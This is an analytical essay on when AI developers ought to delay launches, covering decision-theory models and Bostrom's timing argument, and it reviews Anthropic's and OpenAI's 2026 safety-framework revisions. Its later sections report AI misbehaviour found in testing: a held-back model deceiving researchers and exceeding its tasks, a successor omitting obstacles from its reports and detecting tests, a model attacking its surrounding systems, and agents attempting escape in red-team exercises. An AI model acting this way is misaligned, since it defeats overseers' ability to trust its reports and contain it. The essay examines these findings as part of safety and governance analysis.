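If the developer could launch now, learn the risk and withdraw the system before it did any harm, it would get the full 0.845 without waiting. So 0.045 is also the value a developer loses to irreversibility by building at once. That loss is large enough to change the decision here, but it is far from unlimited.

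### When waiting is worth nothing

Irreversibility alone doesn't justify delay. If the developer learns nothing while it waits, it will face the same choice one period later with the same average risk of 20%, and its expected payoff will be 0.78 instead of 0.80.

Learning more is useful only if it could change the choice. If the two possible risks were 15% and 25%, the average would still be 20%, but building would be better than never building in both cases, so finding out which was true would be useless. The quick biology tests that Anthropic found ambiguous could be useless for the same reason. Suppose that a system with a 39% risk always passes such a test, and that a system with a 1% risk passes it four times out of five. If the system passes, the average risk rises from 20% to about 22%, and building is still worth 0.78. If it fails, the developer knows that the risk is 1%. The developer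 builds either way, so the test has no value, even though it provides some information. A better test would also have no value if investors would make the developer launch whatever the result.

Waiting also requires that the developer can still build afterwards. A delay could turn into a permanent ban, which may leave the developer with 0.70 even when the system was safe. In the example, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a permanent ban is below about 17%. A rival could also launch first. If the rival's system carries a 40% risk, waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that launch is below about 10%.

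If a developer waits and learns nothing, the same reasoning that favoured the first delay can count against later ones. If each further period of waiting loses 0.02 and an answer would be worth 0.045, waiting again is worthwhile only while the chance of an answer stays above about 44% (0.02/0.045). A developer that initially put that chance at 50% may well put it below 44% after several periods without an answer, since the lack of one is some evidence that the question is harder than it looked.

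Waiting may also give somebody time to find a way to meet the standard. The argument against building is only that nobody can meet it in time, and a delay provides more time. Suppose one period of work has a 10% chance of making the standard reachable, and that a system which meets it carries only a 1% risk. Combined with the value of learning about the true risk, this raises the largest loss from delay worth accepting from 0.045 to about 0.06. If waiting taught developers nothing about the risk, the chance of reaching the standard would have to be about 11% to justify a loss of 0.02. So developers who have no hope of measuring the risk may still have reason to wait if engineers are making progress toward the standard.

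### Harm that accumulates

A launch can be a matter of degree. Developers also choose how large a model to train and how many customers to give it to, and the harm may build up with each step. For such choices, the prospect of learning more can be a reason to go further now.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a general condition for whether the prospect of learning more is a reason to go further today or less far. It concerns how much going slightly further today would change the best result a person can expect later. That change depends on what the person will believe by then. If it is a concave function of those beliefs (one that curves downward), better information is a reason to go less far today, and if it is convex, better information is a reason to go further. This is because better information spreads beliefs out. Instead of settling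 on a probability of 20%, for example, people will end up at 1% or 39%, and spreading out the inputs of a concave function lowers its average.

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models people who use a substance in two periods and suffer the harm in the second. The harm depends on their total exposure, and between the periods scientists learn how toxic the substance is. Expecting this news has two opposite effects on how much people should use at first. They can adapt to the news later, which is a reason to put off cutting back. But adapting may also lead them to take more risk later, and a prudent person prepares for that by using less at the start.

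Gollier and his co-authors find that the second effect wins only if prudence is more than twice as large as absolute risk aversion. Writing v for the value a person gets from consumption, with primes for its successive derivatives, the condition is:

−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

The right side measures how much the person dislikes gambles, and the left side measures how much more they save when the future becomes riskier. For a common family of value functions, the condition reduces to a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1. Someone with a coefficient below 1 would accept a coin flip that either doubles or halves their consumption. Strangely, in this model, more cautious people, who would refuse the flip, should use more of the substance now if they expect the science to improve.

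Narain and colleagues object that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the ordinary result may hold without it. They consider the real exceptions special and probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also reports that the result holds widely, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Gollier and Treich, in *Option Value and Precaution*, are less convinced, and think other effects leave this case for precaution with a "weak economic basis".

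A single launch that might end human control is close to the all-or-nothing choice that Arrow and Fisher studied, so these doubts matter little there. They matter more if each release adds to an accumulating danger, for example by spreading knowledge of how to make weapons. A developer that plans twenty such releases can't assume that the prospect of better science is a reason to start slowly, though it may have other reasons, such as a high estimate of the harm.

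### Lessons that come only from building

People who want to build often say that researchers learn very little by waiting, because the system that most needs study doesn't exist yet. Bostrom (2026) makes this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is available, safety researchers can work only on weaker systems and on methods that seem likely to carry over. Once they have AGI, they can run it under tight restrictions, study how it fails and perhaps use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, which he calls a "safety windfall".

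If he is right, this is a good objection to not training the system, but a weaker objection to not launching it, since researchers can study a trained system without releasing it. This holds only if the system is harmless until launch. If it could escape during training, or do serious damage through the company's own staff, starting training would already be the irreversible step.

Some lessons may come only from real use, so a limited launch could be better than either waiting or launching fully. Suppose, in the earlier example, that waiting reveals nothing but a trial with a few customers reveals the true risk. The trial takes one period, which lowers the value by the usual 0.02, and carries a tenth of the danger of a full launch. It is worth about 0.811, compared with 0.80 for building at once and 0.78 for waiting. If the trial carries more than about 18% of the full danger, building at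 once is better than the trial, though an ordinary wait that revealed the risk would be better than either.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* applies similar reasoning to a whole economy, in which people learn over time how dangerous a new technology is. It concludes that adoption should usually be slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly. This is a good argument for starting small when a small start limits the damage, as it might with fraud or faulty medical advice. It is less helpful if one copy of a system in one company could cause the whole catastrophe, because then a trial is nearly as dangerous as full adoption.

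A trial can also mislead, because a system might behave well with a thousand customers and badly with a billion, or behave well only while it has little power. The developer would then accept the trial's downsides without learning how the system behaves at larger scale or with more power.

### Delay is irreversible too

According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. If a superintelligent AI could save most of them, a government that mistakenly delayed it could later end the delay but couldn't bring back the people who died during it. Bostrom therefore thinks developing AI is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, to which it is often compared.

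Bostrom also doubts that people would end a mistaken delay. A short pause for safety work could become a permanent ban, either formally or through repeated extensions. Governments might keep postponing a launch the way swimmers keep putting off getting into cold water, and the people in charge might always be too young and healthy to feel much urgency. He thinks competition would probably prevent this where several parties can build advanced AI. He worries more about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion, though that is also the arrangement most likely to make a pause hold.

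Ending a pause doesn't necessarily restore the earlier situation. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains new models, the first project after the pause could advance extremely fast, in a world with less experience of weaker systems. Precaution can also require investments that nobody can quickly reverse. Gollier and colleagues relay the example of a firm that installs pollution-control equipment, then learns that the damage from pollution is small, but can't instantly get rid of the equipment. Refitting chip factories so that they can no longer make chips for training would have the same drawback on a much larger scale.

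These objections weaken the second half of the asymmetry claim, and how much they weaken it depends on what a year of delay costs. Bostrom tries to calculate that cost for people now alive. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

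(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch raised the average only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67%. Each limit has the form B/(B + L), with value measured in years of life. The 97% limit is high because the model compares a possible gain of 1,360 years with a possible loss of 40.

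### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of launching later, when the system may be safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5% of people (one in 40) die each year that they wait. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as:

p × r > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Here p is the current risk and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a launch and m₁ after a successful one. The left side is the risk that a year's work removes. The right side is the share of people who would die during the wait and would have benefited from launching, with a small correction for deaths that occur even after a successful launch.

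Applied to two starting risks, the formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait from a 20% risk | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 5% | None | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

An early launch is favoured when safety work progresses either very slowly or very quickly. If safety work removes only 1% of a 50% risk each year, waiting a year reduces the risk by half a percentage point. During that year 2.5% of people die, and a launch would have saved half of them, so waiting does more harm than good. If safety work removes 90% of the risk each year, a 50% risk falls to 5% in one year and 0.5% in two, after which further waiting gains little. The longest waits are justified at rates in between, when progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but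 too slow to finish soon.

By this calculation, someone who starts at a 50% risk with progress of 10% a year should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19%, which is 190,000 times the proposed limit of one in a million. So the model supports waiting in many cases, but it doesn't support waiting until a system meets anything like the strictest standards.

The answers change if people value each year of life 3% less than the year before it. The 1,400 years after a successful launch are then worth about 33 present years, and the 40 years without one are worth about 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. With a 50% risk and 1% progress, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting about 29 years.

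But if life after a launch would also be much better, impatience can be a reason to launch sooner, since waiting postpones the better life. If life would be only twice as good, the same person should again launch immediately. If it would be ten times as good, discounting raises the risk at which they should launch from about 71% to 80%.

Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying now, which suggests that later years matter less to them than earlier ones. Bostrom adjusts for this using a figure from health economics, but in the simplest model the adjustment lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40. So the disagreement about timing depends less on ordinary caution than on how people value a very long life.

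### Reaching the capability quickly and launching slowly

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. He separates the time until AGI is available from any deliberate pause after that and before full deployment. He expects a windfall, so safety progress is very rapid in the first weeks or months of the pause and fast for the next year or so. It then returns to its earlier, moderate rate for a few years before slowing almost to nothing.

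On these assumptions, a pause improves safety most if it comes just after the capability arrives. The best pause often lasts a few months or a few years, and in some scenarios it is worth speeding up the earlier work to reach that point sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also models safety tests. The developer begins with seven equally likely values for the risk, from 1% to 99%, and a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The developer runs the first test once safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, to an average of 40%. A pass lowers that average to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. The developer then launches early after good results and late after bad ones, instead of picking a date in advance. Waiting for results therefore has value in this model, although the paper mostly argues against long delays. Tests of this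 kind can reveal a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

The advice depends on three conditions. Safety progress must come in the order Bostrom assumes, for which he gives plausible reasons but no measurements. The system must be safe to study, and the developer must actually stop when it reaches AGI. He grants that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on them, and that the leading companies are at most a few months apart. If several of them hurry towards AGI, they may reach it at nearly the same time, when each has the most to gain by launching first. A developer could pause for two months by using up its own lead, but a two-year pause would need the kind of agreement that he fears could become permanent.

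A medical breakthrough would make delay much less harmful. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without AGI. Waiting 50 years would then do less harm than waiting ten years does now. He treats this as a variation on the main model and doesn't estimate how likely it is. That seems a significant omission, since AI systems well short of superintelligence might produce some of the medical advances.

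### People alive now and people who come later

All these results count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom says so and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this restriction striking in someone whose earlier writing helped establish longtermism, the view that the distant future matters enormously. He suspects that the restriction will let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions that others will still draw from the paper.

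Restricting the analysis to people now alive greatly shortens the recommended wait. Suppose instead that someone cares only about whether humanity survives, and that humanity faces a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from causes that superintelligence could remove. A year's delay then loses at most 0.1% of what this person cares about, instead of 2.5%. If the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, they should wait about 38 years, until it is below 1%. For people now alive, the recommended wait was nine years, with a 19% risk at launch.

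Even modest concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait. If people were willing to give up a tenth of their own expected years for this, they could extend the nine-year wait to nearly 20 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6%.

Haggstrom also objects that the model counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom acknowledges that people care about their relatives, but argues that this roughly cancels out, because grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe while grandchildren want their grandparents to live. Haggstrom points out that this argument covers only people who already exist. The model leaves out people's wish for humanity to continue after their own death.

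Haggstrom's other complaint is about consent. Patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, whereas a launch exposes billions of people to a risk that others have chosen. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in his paper, but he acknowledges that people's interests differ, since the old and the sick have less time to wait and those with miserable lives have less to lose. He regards this as a reason to launch earlier, if policy should give priority to the worse off. Because interests differ, a launch date that suits a dying patient may also be a bad bet for a healthy child, and averaging their interests doesn't settle which of them should decide.

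Because the test uses averages, a launch could pass it even if it were certain to kill most people. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. If a launch killed 96% of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each, the average would be 56 years, which is more than 40. Few people would accept that bargain, and those who wouldn't must care about something other than average life expectancy, such as how the years are shared or whether anyone has a right to impose the loss. The model also treats death as the worst outcome, so it can't account for a future in which people survive under permanent oppression.

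Bostrom mainly answers that he is examining one moral view at a time. He has told critics that he wouldn't defend this one as correct, all things considered, but that it deserves some weight in a more plausible mixture of views. He also says in the paper that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. This is a fair defence of the research, since other work, including his own from 2003, has examined the interests of future generations and found that very long delays can be justified. But it doesn't justify quoting the 97% as the risk that society should accept. Under the method for adding up moral views, that figure needs to be combined with the views it leaves out, and a great deal is at stake according to those views.

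### Economic growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

An invented example shows why. Suppose consumption grows 8% a year with the AI running and not at all without it, but running the AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. The planner should keep the AI running as long as the extra growth is worth more than the risk, which here means until a year of life is worth eight times a year's consumption (8%/1%).

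If each doubling of consumption always adds the same amount of well-being, the planner should switch the AI off after about 25 years, at a total extinction risk of about 22%. If well-being levels off faster, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the planner should switch it off after about three years, at a total risk of about 3%. Rich people have more to lose by dying and gain less from extra consumption, so the planner stops much earlier when that gain shrinks quickly.

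The AI in Jones's model can be switched off, while Bostrom's model concerns the timing of an irreversible launch. Jones's model therefore suggests stopping after a time, and Bostrom's suggests waiting and then going ahead. In both, the case for accepting a large risk depends mostly on medicine. Jones finds that the tolerable risk rises greatly if the AI also lowers death rates, presumably because longer lives don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption does. A developer whose system would make people richer but wouldn't help them live longer therefore can't use Bostrom's 97% to justify launching it.

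### What remains of the asymmetry

A mistaken delay and a catastrophic launch both do permanent harm. The delay causes deaths every year it lasts, but the survivors can still notice the mistake and end it, whereas a catastrophic launch destroys everything at once and may leave nobody to correct the error. This difference mostly disappears if the delay is likely to become permanent.

By Bostrom's figures, people now alive who face a 20% risk should wait another year if the year's work would reduce that risk by about two percentage points. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, someone who cares only about humanity's survival needs a reduction of less than a tenth of a percentage point to justify the wait. So two people who agree on the risk and on the speed of safety work can still disagree about whether to wait, because they require different reductions in risk.

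On either view, a developer that cites the asymmetry to justify a year's delay should be able to say what it expects to learn or fix in that time, and which result would lead it to launch. If it can't, waiting only postpones the choice between building and never building, and people will die in the meantime.

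## Revising a standard that cannot be met: Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Suppose a harbour authority limits a ferry to 100 passengers because its lifeboats have 100 seats, and the operator wants to carry 150. If he shows that somebody miscounted and the lifeboats really seat 150, raising the limit would be a correction. He might instead say that he can't buy more lifeboats before autumn and that people need to travel. Raising the limit would then be a concession, because there would still be only 100 seats.

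A concession can be the right decision. If the ferry is evacuating a burning island, it is better to take 150 people than to leave 50 behind. But the passengers should know that 50 of them have no seat, and somebody other than the operator should check that there is a fire. Four questions help to tell the two kinds of revision apart when an AI developer rewrites its safety standard, and to judge a concession once it has made one:

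1. Does the developer name the premise it rejects?
2. Would its reason still hold if the old standard were easy to meet?
3. Does it state the risk that remains?
4. Does anyone besides the developer judge the revision?

The second question distinguishes the miscount from the shortage of lifeboats. If lifeboats were free, there would be no shortage, but a miscount would still be a reason to change the limit. A developer could answer all four questions well and still be wrong about the risk.

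### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when its models did little more than chat. The policy tied a set of safeguards to each capability level and numbered the sets by AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it wanted the policy to force it to treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models. It thinks this partly worked, since its staff built better filters for dangerous content to comply with ASL-3.

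Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, replaced that arrangement before Anthropic reached the higher levels. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic gives three reasons. Its evidence about dangerous capabilities is ambiguous, so its public case is weak. The political climate has turned against regulation. The safeguards it had in mind for the most capable models are very hard for one company to build alone. Its example is RAND's top level of security, which RAND called "currently not possible" and thought would probably require help from the national security community.

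The safeguards for ASL-4 and above were still largely undefined, so Anthropic could have set requirements that were easy to meet. It says it chose not to because that would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Anthropic deserves credit for this, because easy requirements would have permitted the same launches while making the standard look complete.

Instead, the new policy contains two lists of safeguards. The first has those that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do. The second is more ambitious, and has those that Anthropic thinks would manage the risk adequately if the whole industry adopted them. Until the other companies adopt the second list, Anthropic plans to follow only the first.

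Anthropic does fairly well on the first question. None of its reasons implies that the risk is low, and the industry list suggests that it hasn't changed its mind about how much risk is acceptable. It rejects restraint, or at least the idea that one company can achieve it. But Anthropic doesn't compare the risk from its own systems with the risk from its rivals' in the announcement, which it would need to do to justify going ahead.

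Judged by the second question, the revision is a concession. If any company could easily reach RAND's top level of security, Anthropic would have no reason to make reaching it conditional on what others do, and the political climate would hardly matter. The grey zone looks more like a mistake in the original standard, because a threshold is badly designed if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. But the same ambiguity didn't stop Anthropic from activating the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. Unclear tests are much more of a problem when a company can't put the required safeguards in place.

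The third question gets a better answer than one might expect from a concession. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk and describes any gaps between its own safeguards and the ones it recommends to the industry. One of the main claims in the August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", meaning that its models probably don't have seriously harmful aims that nobody has noticed. Readers can compare "very unlikely" with a limit on acceptable risk only if it comes with a number, because one reader may take it to mean 5% and another may take it to mean 0.01%.

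Outsiders have a limited role. In certain circumstances, the policy requires external experts to review Risk Reports. Anthropic appoints these experts, who must have no major conflicts of interest. They see the report with few or no redactions and publish their criticisms, but the announcement gives them no power to block a launch. In February Anthropic said that its models did not yet require such a review, though it was already running pilots. The August report also includes a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so hardly an outside reviewer.

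As with any revision, Anthropic can undo this one only until it leads to a launch. Anthropic named no test result that would bring the old commitment back. It is mainly waiting for governments and other companies to act.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics say that it did, because a promise to stop is worth something only if the company keeps it when stopping hurts, and Anthropic replaced this one before it could hurt much. People had relied on the promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and Anthropic says the principles behind the policy helped inform early AI laws.

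Anthropic also says it recognised at the start that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for it to achieve alone. It hoped that by then the world would see the danger and governments would help. So it made the commitment knowing that it might one day face a requirement it couldn't meet by itself. The only new fact in February was that the help hadn't come, and a promise to stop would have mattered in exactly that situation.

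A broken promise also makes the next one less credible. A rival deciding whether to hold back has to guess whether Anthropic would do the same, and now has a reason to guess that it wouldn't. The replacement gives the rival little evidence to judge by. Anthropic has a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it describes as nonbinding, and it grades its own progress towards them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed one goal in October, almost three months early, by developing an in-house method for finding ways around its weapons filters that does at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. That may be a real achievement, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

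The defence of revising the requirement is that the alternatives were worse. Anthropic could have kept the requirement and stopped when a model triggered it. If RAND is right, Anthropic could not then have resumed until a government helped, while companies with weaker safeguards carried on and took less and less notice of it. Or Anthropic could have kept the requirement and never quite concluded that a model had triggered it, which honest people could have done without noticing because the tests were so ambiguous.

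An unreachable target is also a poor way to motivate people. ASL-3 was demanding but feasible, and it produced better safeguards. Anthropic argues that ambitious but achievable goals will keep improving them. The company also made the change before reaching the higher levels, rather than when it had a finished model that needed approval.

One later event gives the argument about honesty some support. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met its policy's threshold concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A company that had to stop training as a result would probably have waited for firmer evidence. But investors were about to rely on the document,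 so Anthropic's candour may have owed more to its lawyers than to the new policy. Anthropic was also judging itself by a threshold it had updated earlier that year.

The critics seem right that Anthropic gave up a promise people had reasonably relied on, even though it had called the policy a "living document" from the beginning. That doesn't mean Anthropic should have kept the promise, since stopping alone might have made everyone less safe if a careless rival would have taken its place. But Anthropic was the only judge of whether that was so. It could have kept the pledge to pause and let outside reviewers release it if they found that its rivals' conduct had made pausing pointless. That would still have been a concession, but people would have had much more reason to trust it.

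### Holding back without a rule

By November Anthropic was holding back anyway. It had delayed pretraining its next flagship model, postponed the full internal use of a frontier model, and paused the general release of new ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models. Amodei says that no incident prompted the pretraining delay, and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January.

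These decisions reject no premise, and Anthropic can reverse all of them in a day. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in a personal newsletter, complains about this, saying that nobody outside the company saw the original November date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The newsletter adds that the prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect Anthropic's model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) against theft. So the company delayed a model to improve the kind of security it had said in February it could not perfect alone. The newsletter accepts that something really was moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

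Amodei's essay is also more explicit than the February announcement about why Anthropic builds AI at all. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely.

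The last remark suggests that Amodei's case for building depends mostly on his belief that it can be done safely. Authoritarian states would presumably go on building after Anthropic had stopped, and the possible benefits would be just as large, so neither of the first two reasons would lead him to stop. Stopping could still make sense, since a company that can't build safely has little to offer over a careless one. The important question is then what would convince Amodei that building safely is impossible. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careful work matters and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate" for what comes next.

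### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI's standard is its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical model, the framework also requires such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process.

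In the framework, OpenAI also concedes in advance that it may adjust its requirements if, for example, another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. In that example, it is fairly clear that the rejected premise is that restraint will work, because restraint has already failed. The condition is also stricter than the usual argument that "they will build it anyway", since it requires a rival to have already released a model.

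The proviso about overall risk rules out more for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already use a rival's model to break into hospitals, a second model with the same abilities may add little risk. But each new system that might escape human control by itself adds a new danger. If two such systems each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19%. So OpenAI could fairly use the proviso for some kinds of misuse, but would find it hard to use for loss of control. In its posts about Astra, OpenAI didn't mention the proviso and relied on its own safeguards.

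### OpenAI's decisions from August to November

On 7 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was then unreleased. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. It put the burden of proof on safety here, since it acted before it had established that Astra was Critical. A series of further decisions followed:

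| Decision | Premise it implicitly rejected | Could OpenAI undo it? | What OpenAI was waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause, announced 18 August | None | Yes | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
| Largest training run on hold until 28 August | None | Yes | Evidence from smaller runs about behaviour and safeguards |
| Astra released, September | (4), that nobody can meet the standard | Only in part | Further tests of its abilities and safeguards |
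| Training stopped again, 20 September to 1 October | None | Yes | Tests of whether AI agents could still break out |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, late September | None | Yes | Better conduct and stronger safeguards |
| GPT-6.2 Astra released, 17 November | (4) | Only in part | Nothing further |

The August pauses were substantive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security work brought great cost and delays to frontier research, and that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety, and that the framework had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. The framework's text is a little looser, because it allows a developer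 whose safeguards are ready to continue.

OpenAI clearly stated that its largest run was on hold so that it could see how models behaved in smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment, meaning that models behave as their developers intend. When it explained the restart in *Path to Astra* (2026), it mentioned its new safety and security requirements and reported good alignment results for Astra, but it did not say which of those results had decided the restart. Just over three weeks later, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models.

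OpenAI seems to have used the second pause well. In tests, teams of AI agents tried to escape from the company's research environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these before it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This fits the conditions under which waiting is useful, since the tests could and did change what OpenAI did next.

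But the company announced the restart only on 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders apparently could not tell whether the pause was still on. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, two independent safety organisations, had reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system from a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The episode is a good reason to ask the fourth question, because the outsiders found problems that OpenAI evidently hadn't.

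### Whether Astra met the standard

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it that month. It said that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and that it had therefore met its own standard. It didn't claim that the risk was exaggerated or that rivals had forced it to release the model. Someone with a stricter standard, such as Russell's demand for proof that convinces scientists, will see this as a disagreement about what the standard should be.

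The evidence was mostly a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. In another set of tests, the models could attack the systems around them instead of doing their task. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original setting, and Astra never did.

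Those are large improvements, but they don't show how much risk is left. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3%. The 91.5% covers only the model's own refusals, and OpenAI has further safeguards for the requests that get through. OpenAI's leaders decide whether all this is "sufficient". A developer with a standard like this can revise it without changing its wording, by accepting less as sufficient. OpenAI may not have done so, but an outsider couldn't rule it out by reading the framework.

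Withdrawing Astra wouldn't undo an attack that somebody had already carried out with it. OpenAI limited this risk by initially giving only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. In November it did the same with GPT-6 Cyber, another Critical model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used that model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that the browser's maker rated as high severity. A developer that held back every Critical model would leave such flaws for somebody else to find.

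### The model OpenAI held back and its replacement

In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because of what the company's own tests had shown. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its scope and authorisation, or at telling users what kind of work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

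Since OpenAI named two faults, anyone could look for them in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had, but was somewhat more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That sounds a lot like the second fault, though GPT-6.2 Astra may still be far better than the version OpenAI held back.

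It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring. OpenAI published all of this itself, so the third question has a decent answer. The fourth is harder to answer. According to Bloomberg, the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The people who judged the model ready therefore had a large financial stake in that judgment, though this doesn't show that OpenAI released the model too early.

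### The framework OpenAI promised to rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI said that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover training and release together and to better reflect what future models can do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. By early December OpenAI had apparently not published a new version. In May OpenAI (2026) had issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union and keeps the older framework as the foundation. OpenAI still used the High and Critical thresholds when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement.

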